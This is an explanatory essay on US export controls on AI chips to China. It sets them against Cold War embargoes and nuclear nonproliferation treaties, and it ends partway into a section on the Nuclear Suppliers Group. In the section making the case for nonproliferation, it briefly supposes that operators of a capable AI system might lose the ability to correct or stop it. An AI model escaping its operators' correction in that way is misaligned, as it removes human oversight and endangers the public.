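# Denying AI to Rivals or Binding Every State: Export Controls and Nonproliferation Regimes for Advanced AI

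## AI chips, US export controls and the fear of AGI spreading

Export controls are laws that require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Nonproliferation is the older aim of stopping a dangerous technology from spreading. Governments have pursued it for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons through treaties and through agreements among the states that sell the ingredients. Both ideas now figure in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Both rely on the fact that advanced AI takes an enormous amount of computing and very few companies can make the chips for it.

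### Training compute and the chips that supply it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters a little at a time, using huge quantities of text and other data, to improve the model's outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is its training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

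The total computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the number of seconds they run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days, deliver about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer with only 1,000 of the same chips would need 1,000 days, nearly three years, to do the same training run. So a shortage of chips mainly delays training, and a developer who finds a way to train with fewer operations can recover some of the lost time.

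US officials focused on chips because of the "scaling laws", the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers put more compute into them. Chris McGuire, who handled China technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, described this reasoning in 2026 on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. In 2021 and 2022, some of his colleagues were certain that the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it likely but far from guaranteed. They agreed that restricting chips was worth doing either way, partly because chips were the input the United States could control. McGuire is defending a policy he helped to write, but the controls came out a month before ChatGPT, which supports his account.

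*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI chips as "the high-performance processors used to train and run AI models". While an ordinary processor does a few operations at a time, very fast, an AI chip does thousands at once. This suits training, where most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. The chip also has to fetch those numbers from memory quickly enough to keep busy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, uses both processing speed and memory speed to decide which chips count as too powerful. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS set one such threshold at a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers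 it handles, and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, falls below that threshold.

The same chips also run a trained model each time a user asks it a question. A country short of chips therefore has less capacity to train new models and to use the ones it has.

### Where the supply chain narrows

Making an AI chip involves companies in several countries. Nvidia designs most AI chips but leaves the manufacturing to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. TSMC depends on machines it can't make itself. The Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography equipment, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The machines that lay down thin films, etch them away and inspect the result come largely from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. By McGuire's count, those four companies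 and ASML produce the vast majority of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment.

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain where the few firms or states in control can cut others off. McGuire calls chipmaking equipment the foundation of the whole policy. A country that can't buy chips can try to make them, but if it can't buy the machines either, it first has to reinvent several of the world's most difficult industrial products.

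The controls of October 2022 therefore covered both. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for advanced chips and for equipment going to Chinese factories that made sufficiently advanced chips. For processors, this meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (a smaller number means a more advanced process). Factories with Chinese owners faced a "presumption of denial", meaning the Bureau would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. The Bureau also barred Americans from supporting production at such factories without a licence. Chipmaking machines need specialists to install and service them, and within days American suppliers had stopped installing equipment in Chinese factories and pulled their workers out, according to Steinfeld's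 law-journal article *Chips, China and Choke Points* (May 2025).

It is uncertain how long the chokepoints will last. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judged that China could not make enough leading-edge chips for its own needs, and that too few of the chips from its advanced production lines worked. But it also said that the American position depended on current circumstances and that any forecast of Chinese capability was highly uncertain.

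### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Most of the companies at the chokepoints aren't American. Washington can ask their governments to impose matching controls, and has sometimes done so. It can also use the foreign direct product rule, which doesn't depend on those governments' agreement.

*§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can bring an item made abroad by a foreign company under US export law in two ways. The item may be the "direct product" of specified technology or software, such as American chip-design software, or it may come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. The Bureau's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential American machine can be enough to bring a plant's output under the rules.

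Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip entirely by itself and sends the design to TSMC. No American firm has touched it. TSMC's factory, however, relies on American etching and inspection machines, so the finished chip counts as a foreign direct product. The next test is whether the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list. Then comes the destination: is it going to China, or to a company with its headquarters there, wherever in the world that company wants delivery? If the answers are yes and TSMC knows it, TSMC needs a licence from Washington to hand over a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer. (Coming under US export law doesn't always lead to this. Plenty of foreign direct products need no licence at all.)

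Steinfeld recounts that in August 2020 the first Trump administration widened the rule to cut off a single company, the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, from goods that foreign suppliers made with American technology. McGuire says his team inverted that logic in the 2022 rule, which kept certain chips from a whole country instead of almost all chips from one company.

The rule's reach depends on American tools remaining indispensable. McGuire thinks nobody can design them out of the advanced supply chain, but the rule would not cover a Chinese factory that managed without them. An administration can tighten or loosen the Bureau's controls in a week, because Congress has exempted the Bureau from most of the procedures that slow other American agencies, including the duty to publish a draft and invite comments first.

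### US controls from 2022 to 2026

Both have happened. The Bureau announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, with the aim of holding back China's military and AI capabilities, and the restrictions on chips took effect on 21 October. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it widened the technical limits and closed loopholes. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more manufacturing equipment. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration announced in May it would not enforce. By McGuire's account the new administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China under the Biden limits, in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in December agreed to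 let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. The Bureau wrote that last decision into its rules on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review, on condition, among others, that shipments of a chip to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Then came a tightening. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau released the rule it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which restricts Chinese companies' use of such chips through data centres in other countries and took effect on 19 November. ("Super intelligence" in that title means AI in general, a usage that US officials took up in 2026. In most writing on the subject it means a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.)

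People who follow the controls closely disagree about whether this amounts to a policy. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend of expansion, "albeit in fits and starts". McGuire, speaking before the November rule, called the Trump administration's changes incoherent. The rules do show a trend of expansion, but the amount of compute Chinese developers can get matters most, and by that measure the direction of US policy since December 2025 is hard to call. McGuire estimated that H200 sales, if they went ahead in volume, could add about as much computing capacity as China produces in a year, but he believed that no H200s had shipped yet.

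### The case for stopping the spread

A government might restrict chips simply to keep its army and companies ahead, so nothing so far depends on believing that AI is dangerous in itself. The case for nonproliferation, which follows, rests on that belief.

A sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe. Somebody might use it to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or its operators might lose the ability to correct or stop it. The number of actors able to build such a system grows as chips become more plentiful, methods leak and the cost of reaching any given capability falls. So even if the first builders are careful, somebody has to stop the reckless actors.

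Even if the first builders of dangerous AI systems are careful, the risk of catastrophe can grow as more actors acquire them. Suppose that each actor with such a system has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest. This figure is only illustrative, since the real one is unknown. With *n* actors, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 2 per cent for two actors and about 18 per cent for twenty. If the first two of those twenty became perfectly safe, the total would fall only to about 17 per cent, because the other eighteen would remain as dangerous as before.

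The Carnegie Endowment's survey of the American debate argued that competition between the United States and China already pushes both to cut corners, and that a race among three, four or more would leave each less room for testing and guardrails. If that's right, each actor's own risk would also rise as more joined the race, and holding it fixed at 1 per cent understates the problem.

There are serious objections to this calculation. It treats the actors as independent, but the first builders could use their own systems to find software flaws, detect pathogens early and generally make everyone harder to hurt. If such defences stay ahead of attacks, wider spread is much less dangerous than the calculation implies. Carnegie found that those who favour tight control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, while those who favour selling American AI widely often expect a slow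 transformation over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Opponents of tight control also doubt that it can work, since customers whom Washington turns away can buy from Chinese suppliers. These objections don't refute the conclusion that somebody must stop the reckless, but that conclusion depends on how fast dangerous capabilities arrive and whether defences keep pace, and both are uncertain.

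The argument also leaves open who that somebody is. It could be the government that controls the chokepoints, acting alone and free to build whatever it likes, or a group of states that all accept limits, including the one in front. The two are easy to confuse because a chip licence refused in Washington looks much the same in either case. The advocates of control whom Carnegie interviewed wanted to keep strategic assets at home, preserve America's lead and prevent a race with many players. Only the last of these aims comes from the worry about proliferation, but the same chip controls serve all three.

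On 19 November 2026, the day the latest restrictions took effect, President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), reported new friction between them over the chip restrictions, although they had agreed at earlier meetings to improve communication on the risks of AI. Washington was tightening its controls on the technology while talking to Beijing about its dangers. The practical question for both governments is whether the chip controls are the beginning of a regime against the spread of AGI, which China might one day join, or are different in kind, so that such a regime would need a different starting point.

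## Denial controls: keeping a competitor behind

A denial control is a restriction that one state imposes on a named competitor, without the competitor's consent, to keep it behind. The state imposing the control remains free to build whatever it likes. A restriction that lacks any of these features is not a denial control. If the competitor consented, the restriction would be part of a bargain; if it limited both sides, it would be closer to arms control; and if it named no target, it would be a general rule about who may buy what.

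Keeping a competitor behind is a relative goal. If the leader is *L* months ahead, then in *L* months the rival will have whatever the leader builds today, however dangerous it is. A denial control is meant to increase *L*. It delays when the rival reaches any given capability, but it sets no capability limit for either side.

Denial also differs from sanctions, which a government uses to make another government change its behaviour and can lift once that happens. Førland (1991) argued in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* that Western governments meant their embargo on the Soviet bloc to weaken Soviet military power, never to coerce Soviet leaders into acting differently. A rival can't end a pure denial control by changing its behaviour, because the control is a response to the rival's capability.

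### The American choice in 2022

The chip controls of October 2022 fit this definition fairly well, and some of the officials responsible were open about it. Three weeks before the controls came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech on technology strategy (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had long tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, which leaves room to sell older technology as newer technology arrives. Sullivan called this a "sliding scale" approach and said that for advanced processors and memory chips, the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

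Sullivan used the word "relative" for the policy he was abandoning, but the new goal is also relative, since a lead is measured against a competitor. He placed no limit on the United States. In the same speech, he celebrated $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, which he described as more than the real cost of the Manhattan Project. He also did not suggest asking competitors to agree to anything.

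Sullivan names only Russia in the speech's passage on export controls. He said its army had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He mentions China elsewhere, in discussing scientific talent and investment. The rule of 7 October targeted China, and McGuire later described the goal as the largest possible lead over China in AI.

Not every official would accept that description. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security, as saying that the government did not design export controls to maintain American technological dominance. Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, criticizes the controls but reports Wolf's view as a point against his own reading. The Bureau has always named China's military among its concerns, but Sullivan's speech is hard to read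 as a case for military restrictions alone.

The White House considered an alternative. Sebastian Mallaby raised it with McGuire while hosting *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, the podcast on which McGuire explained the reasoning behind the controls. Washington could have worried less about China and more about terrorists and rogue states, and proposed to Beijing that the two countries jointly control how AI spreads. Mallaby thought the government had to choose between the two approaches, because China would never help police the spread of a technology while the United States was cutting off its supply of chips.

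McGuire said that he and his colleagues had considered joint management with China and rejected it. They judged it "profoundly more risky" than a world with a large American advantage, which they believed they could achieve and make last. They also doubted that China would cooperate in good faith. McGuire told Mallaby that Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War. China was also working against American interests in cyberspace and through its intelligence services, and he thought a joint approach would end with the United States giving away its technology and then losing.

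By this account, the White House ruled out joint management because of how it predicted Beijing would respond. The prediction may well have been right, but it wasn't based on a failed negotiation. Mallaby, who had just been to China, said he had met academics and company heads there who were actively debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. McGuire didn't deny that some cooperation was possible. He pointed out that the United States had quietly worked with Moscow on devices that stop anyone from arming a stolen nuclear weapon, even as the two countries competed in almost everything else.

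A government can therefore run denial controls and still negotiate. In a later interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, Sullivan summed up the Biden approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively enough to avoid conflict. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human, never an AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That commitment applied equally to both countries, while the chip controls remained a denial policy.

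### CoCom and the Cold War embargo

The United States had tried to deny technology to a rival superpower before. In 1949 it set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, with its West European allies, and Japan joined in 1953. The members agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc, and later to communist China. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* describes this as the first coordinated strategy of "technology denial".

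The members put no limits on themselves because limiting Western weapons research would have undermined their strategy. By the early 1950s the NATO countries had decided that they could not match the Soviet bloc in soldiers and conventional weapons, so they would rely on better technology. That committed them to keeping their technology out of Soviet hands and to inventing the next generation before the Soviet Union caught up with the current one.

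CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which held "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the industrial list had three grades. Members embargoed some items and sold others only in limited quantities. They could sell the rest freely, as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

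Suppose a French company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a factory in Hungary. It would ask the French government for an exception, and France would take the request to the committee's weekly meeting in Paris. Each member government would consider the machine's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether Hungary could get something similar elsewhere. In Washington alone, the request would go to officials from five departments, with advice from the CIA. Approval had to be unanimous, so a single refusal could stop the sale.

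CoCom had no treaty behind it and no power to punish a member that ignored a decision. At first, US aid gave members a reason to comply. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. In 1951 Congress passed a law threatening to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but Washington never used it. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

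The value of the exceptions CoCom approved also rose, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, without adjusting for inflation. By then about half of the requests came from the United States, which had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo but also had the most computers to sell. Some companies broke the rules. In 1987 American analysts discovered unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines.

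### A narrow embargo or economic warfare?

The members never fully agreed on their goal. West European governments mostly wanted a narrow embargo on goods of military value. American officials in the early years wanted economic warfare, which Førland defines as a range of policies for weakening the economic base of an adversary's power.

Computer chips show how a narrow embargo differs from economic warfare. In 1982 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union might be able to make enough basic chips for its armed forces, but not for its whole economy. Under a narrow embargo, Western companies could sell it more basic chips, since the armed forces already had theirs. A government waging economic warfare would block those sales, because the shortage was holding back Soviet industry. Either policy might block the transfer of know-how for making basic chips if Soviet engineers could use it to learn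 to make advanced ones.

The case for the broader approach is that a country can shift some of its resources between civilian and military use. If the Soviet Union could import tractors, it could move some of its tractor engineers to tanks. Taken to its conclusion, this argument would justify restricting nearly all trade, and Førland notes that governments ended up embargoing almost everything in both world wars.

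West European governments had more to lose from economic warfare than the United States did. American officials estimated that Western Europe would need $5–6 billion of imports from Eastern Europe during its post-war recovery, and Norway, Denmark and Belgium feared that economic warfare would provoke a Soviet attack. The Korean War brought the allies closer to the American position for a while. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, then fell to about 170 in August 1954, after the fighting had stopped. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) describes a tacit bargain at that point, in which Washington accepted shorter lists and its allies improved their enforcement.

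The narrower approach was hard to maintain even when everyone favoured it. The Bucy Report, produced by a Pentagon task force in 1976, recommended controlling the know-how behind products more than the products themselves. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that the task force saw a danger even in ordinary commercial computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. That reasoning applies to almost any civilian computer.

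Sullivan promised to avoid this with a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence". Triolo argues that the yard has since grown to include entire supply chains. The idea would have been hard to apply to AI chips anyway. McGuire's reasons for wanting a lead include military logistics, battlefield decisions and hacking, but also the "tremendous economic benefits" of being ahead. The same chip can serve all of these, so it's unclear what a purely military embargo on AI chips would look like.

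### What replaced CoCom

CoCom lost its target when the Cold War ended. According to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it and did so on 31 March 1994. They kept using its control lists at home while they negotiated a replacement. Russia and four other former communist states had joined the talks by September 1995, and the new arrangement began in 1996 with 33 members.

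Its founding text states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Many of the members had North Korea and Iran in mind, but they named neither. They also gave up the power to block one another's sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* explains that each government now decides for itself what to export. Members do little more than share a list of sensitive goods and tell one another about certain sales.

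The goods on the lists stayed much the same at first, even though the purpose had changed completely, so a list of restricted technologies doesn't show whether a control is meant for denial. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that since joining, Russia has obstructed updates to the lists and used the information that members share for intelligence gathering. China never joined, and when the United States decided to restrict China's access to chips, it worked alone or with small groups of allies.

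### How could a lead make anyone safer?

Advocates of denial say that a lead makes the world, or at least the United States, safer, and they explain why in two quite different ways.

One theory is that a temporary lead in AI could become permanent. Developers already use AI to write much of the code for new AI systems. At some point, the argument goes, each system will build a better one so fast that nobody else can catch up. Denial then only has to work until the leader reaches that point. Mallaby recalled the head of a major AI company telling him, two or three years earlier, that it wouldn't matter if the controls leaked or didn't last. They only had to slow China down for three or four years, and "this will be over".

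Mallaby now thinks this is far too simple. An AI system that can improve its own code still has to do something useful, and he gave the example of a law firm. Its clients must agree to let an AI see their data, someone has to secure that data against hackers, and the lawyers have to sign many agreements. All of that takes time, however clever the system is. A country three to six months behind on the best models might make up the difference by putting AI to use more quickly.

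McGuire replied that the Biden White House had never tied its policy to a sudden explosion in AI capability. He argues that a lasting lead protects the leader whatever happens. For example, the side with better AI will have the advantage in cyberattack and defence. If China is faster at putting AI to use, American models need to be better just to keep the two countries level. He said that with a lead of 18 to 24 months, no difference in the speed of adoption could close the gap. He also thinks that holding China back limits the spread of dangerous models, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, currently come from Chinese companies.

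McGuire supplied another reason to doubt that the AI race has a finish line, which is distillation. A company that is behind can put huge numbers of questions to a leading model and train its own model on the answers. The better the leading model becomes, the more there is to learn from it. McGuire expects self-improvement to widen the United States' lead, but he also expects China to keep advancing.

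I̶t is unclear how widely his colleagues shared this view.

Triolo says US officials base their case on a race to superintelligence, which they expect to give the winner a decisive military advantage. How long the controls must hold depends on whether that race has a finish line. If it does, a few years of leaky controls might be enough. If it doesn't, the United States has to maintain its lead indefinitely, as NATO did for four decades, against a rival trying to get around every restriction.

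Neither theory offers much protection against a mistake by the leader. A comfortable lead could give American companies time to test their systems properly, but each month of extra testing shortens the lead by a month. A government that wants the largest possible lead therefore always has a reason not to use it for testing.

### How large is the lead?

Researchers can measure a lead in months by picking a level of performance on a test and comparing the dates when each side first reached it. If an American model reaches that level in January and a Chinese one in September, the lead is eight months, though it could be three on a different test. The measured lead also depends on whether researchers include models that companies have not released.

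McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts China eight months behind but doesn't specify a test or set of models. Mallaby's estimate of three to six months is also a rough judgement, based on the models that Chinese companies have released. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts open-weight models four months behind. Open-weight and Chinese models overlap heavily, but a Chinese company can keep its best model private. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gives four to seven months on cyber tasks alone. These figures are closer together than one might expect, but they don't confirm one another because they measure different things.

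McGuire also thinks the lead could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its controls as part of the "maximum pressure" campaign he advocates. He calls that "an eternity in AI development", which fits his claim that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is a fourfold difference in capability, and a 24-month lead is a 64-fold difference. But it's hard to know what a doubling in capability means in practice, and he doesn't show how he arrived at 18 to 24 months.

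None of these figures measures how much the chip controls have achieved. The observed lead is the lead the United States would have had anyway, plus whatever the controls added. On McGuire's figure, the controls added six months if Chinese companies would have been two months behind without them, and nothing if they would have been eight months behind regardless. American companies also had more money and an early start, while Chinese companies have been able to use smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation.

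Chinese AI companies keep saying that a shortage of computing power is holding them back, and McGuire reasonably takes them at their word. This is some evidence that the controls have added to the lead over China, but it doesn't show by how many months. McGuire expects the effect to grow as training requires more chips, and China might be unable to train a leading model in a reasonable time by 2027 or 2028. A widening gap would only partly support this prediction, because he also expects self-improving AI to widen the gap.

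Historians have the same difficulty assessing CoCom, even with the whole record available. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA revealed that the Soviets had been catching up faster than expected in the military use of chips, because enforcement was weak. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the embargo probably mattered, but that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology may have mattered more. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing it, so even an accurate estimate of what CoCom achieved would be a poor guide to what the chip controls can do.

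## Universal regimes: rules that bind the leader too

A universal regime is a set of rules that any state can join and that binds every member, including the leading state. Members consent to it, and it aims to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, or to eliminate that capability, rather than to extend one state's lead.

"Obligations," though, could mean destroying a weapon or merely attending talks about destroying it. Governments use the term "nonproliferation" for at least three regime designs, and the leader has to do very different things under each.

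### Three designs with one name

In an equal ban, every member accepts the same prohibition. The main example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. No member may have chemical weapons, and members with stockpiles, including the United States and Russia, had to destroy them.

A tiered regime gives recognised holders of a technology different duties from everyone else. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and all other members promise never to get any.

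In a supplier group, the states that make a technology agree on which buyers to refuse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does this for reactors, uranium and the equipment to process it, and the Missile Technology Control Regime does it for missiles. A supplier group isn't strictly a universal regime, because the buyers have no seat in it. CoCom was also a supplier group, so you can't tell from the design alone whether the members are trying to hold back a rival.

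| | Equal ban: Chemical Weapons Convention | Tiered regime: Non-Proliferation Treaty | Supplier group: Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every member, in the same way | Every member, with lighter duties for five nuclear powers | Only the exporting states in the group, by a political promise |
| What is forbidden | Making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons | For the five: handing over nuclear weapons, or helping non-nuclear states to get them. For the rest: making or acquiring them | Selling listed nuclear goods to buyers who don't meet the group's conditions |
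| What members get | Rivals without chemical weapons, help if attacked, and freer trade in chemicals | Neighbours without the bomb, help with civilian nuclear power, and a promise of disarmament talks | Some assurance that competitors won't take the sales they refuse |
| Who inspects | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in all member states | The International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory inspections only in non-nuclear states | Nobody inspects the members, who require their buyers to accept the Agency's inspections |
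| How a state leaves | 90 days' notice, with reasons | Three months' notice, with reasons | It stops following the guidelines |

More than two decades before the oldest of these, the United States proposed something stricter than any of them.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

On 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In the speech, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with the raw materials. Countries could do safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence from the Authority, but only the Authority could research atomic explosives.

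The argument for ownership was that it made cheating easy to recognise. If only the Authority could run uranium plants, any other plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

Baruch built on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists had produced a few months earlier. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its UN Security Council veto to block it. He thought there would be no time for a long debate. He said another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might manage it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

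The plan would have bound the leader. The United States would have stopped making bombs, disposed of its existing ones and given the Authority its know-how, but only once an "adequate system for control" was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch added that all of this was subject to America's constitutional processes, so the Senate might also have had a say.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko's draft gave governments three months to destroy their stocks and left the details of control for later.

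Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have let foreigners survey its uranium, given up its own bomb project and opened a very secretive country to inspection. If Washington had then judged the controls inadequate, it would still have had its bombs and would have known much more about potential Soviet targets. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise, with no inspectors in place to find a hidden Soviet programme. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history by the US Energy Department's information office, the Soviet Union did in fact continue a crash effort to build a bomb throughout the negotiations. The United States was also bringing its troops home from Europe and saw the bomb as its counterweight to the Soviet army.

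Either way, one side carried nearly all the risk that the other would break its word. Baruch proposed to move in stages, which could have divided the risk, with some bombs dismantled for each group of mines opened. But he left dismantling the bombs until the end. Even after giving up its weapons, the United States would still have had scientists who knew how to build them, an advantage that no sequence could have removed.

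The veto was a further obstacle. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the United Nations of 1946, and the veto protected it from a majority friendly to Washington. When the Commission voted on the plan on 31 December, the Soviet Union abstained, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Commission approved the plan anyway, but the approval achieved nothing because the Soviet Union was the country whose participation mattered most. OSTI calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

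Stalin might have rejected any order of steps. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid careful attention to their position at the UN without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Still, Soviet officials kept to their objection about the order. In November 1948, a draft directive to their delegation dismissed production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The order of steps gave them a good enough reason to refuse, whether or not it was the real one. Until its last stage, the Baruch Plan would have affected Moscow much as a denial control does, because the rival would have stopped while the leader kept what it had.

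### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, article by article

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had the bomb too. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that nobody could force the nuclear powers to disarm or everyone else to give up the right to build weapons. A treaty therefore had to serve the interests of states without the bomb while tolerating, at least for a time, the arsenals of those that had it.

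The resulting *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two tiers. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and the last two did not join until 1992. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by disarming. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block under Article VIII.

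Article I bars the nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and from helping a non-nuclear state to make or acquire them. The ban on help covers only non-nuclear states, so the United States may help Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, to design a bomb but may not give it one. Article I does not limit the number or power of the weapons a nuclear state builds for itself.

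Article II places the matching duty on non-nuclear members, which may not receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them.

Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps account of their nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that none of it goes into weapons. The nuclear powers have no such duty, though all five have let the Agency inspect some civilian sites. The article does bind them as exporters, because no member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material is under safeguards.

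Article IV contains much of what the non-nuclear states got in return. Every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members undertake to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. This promise causes trouble because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. A government can therefore come close to a weapon without breaking the treaty. It can then withdraw under Article X on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

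Article VI is the only part of the treaty that deals with the nuclear powers' own arsenals. It commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or warhead numbers, and inspectors have nothing to check.

Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the five haven't honoured it. The treaty took effect in 1970, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads by the usual estimates. The nuclear powers reply that it has since fallen to around 12,000. But the United States and Russia made most of that reduction through their own decisions and agreements with each other, and the five have never opened joint negotiations on eliminating their weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the unanimous opinion that states must both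 pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everybody, an equal ban in the terms used here, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

Even the agreements between Washington and Moscow have become fragile. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026. In January, Petrovics (2026) urged the Trump administration to accept a Russian offer to extend it for a year, in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*.

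The complaint seems largely justified if Article VI is read as a promise of results, and harder to prove if it is only a promise to talk. How much the failure matters is also disputed. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) set out the argument that the nuclear powers must, over time, show they are willing to eliminate their weapons if nearly 200 states are to stay motivated. But in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years were up and its members could have let it eventually lapse, they extended it indefinitely, giving up their best leverage while the promise of disarmament was still unmet. Most of them probably valued having neighbours without the bomb enough to stay in anyway.

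### Why the Soviet Union was inside the Suppliers Group

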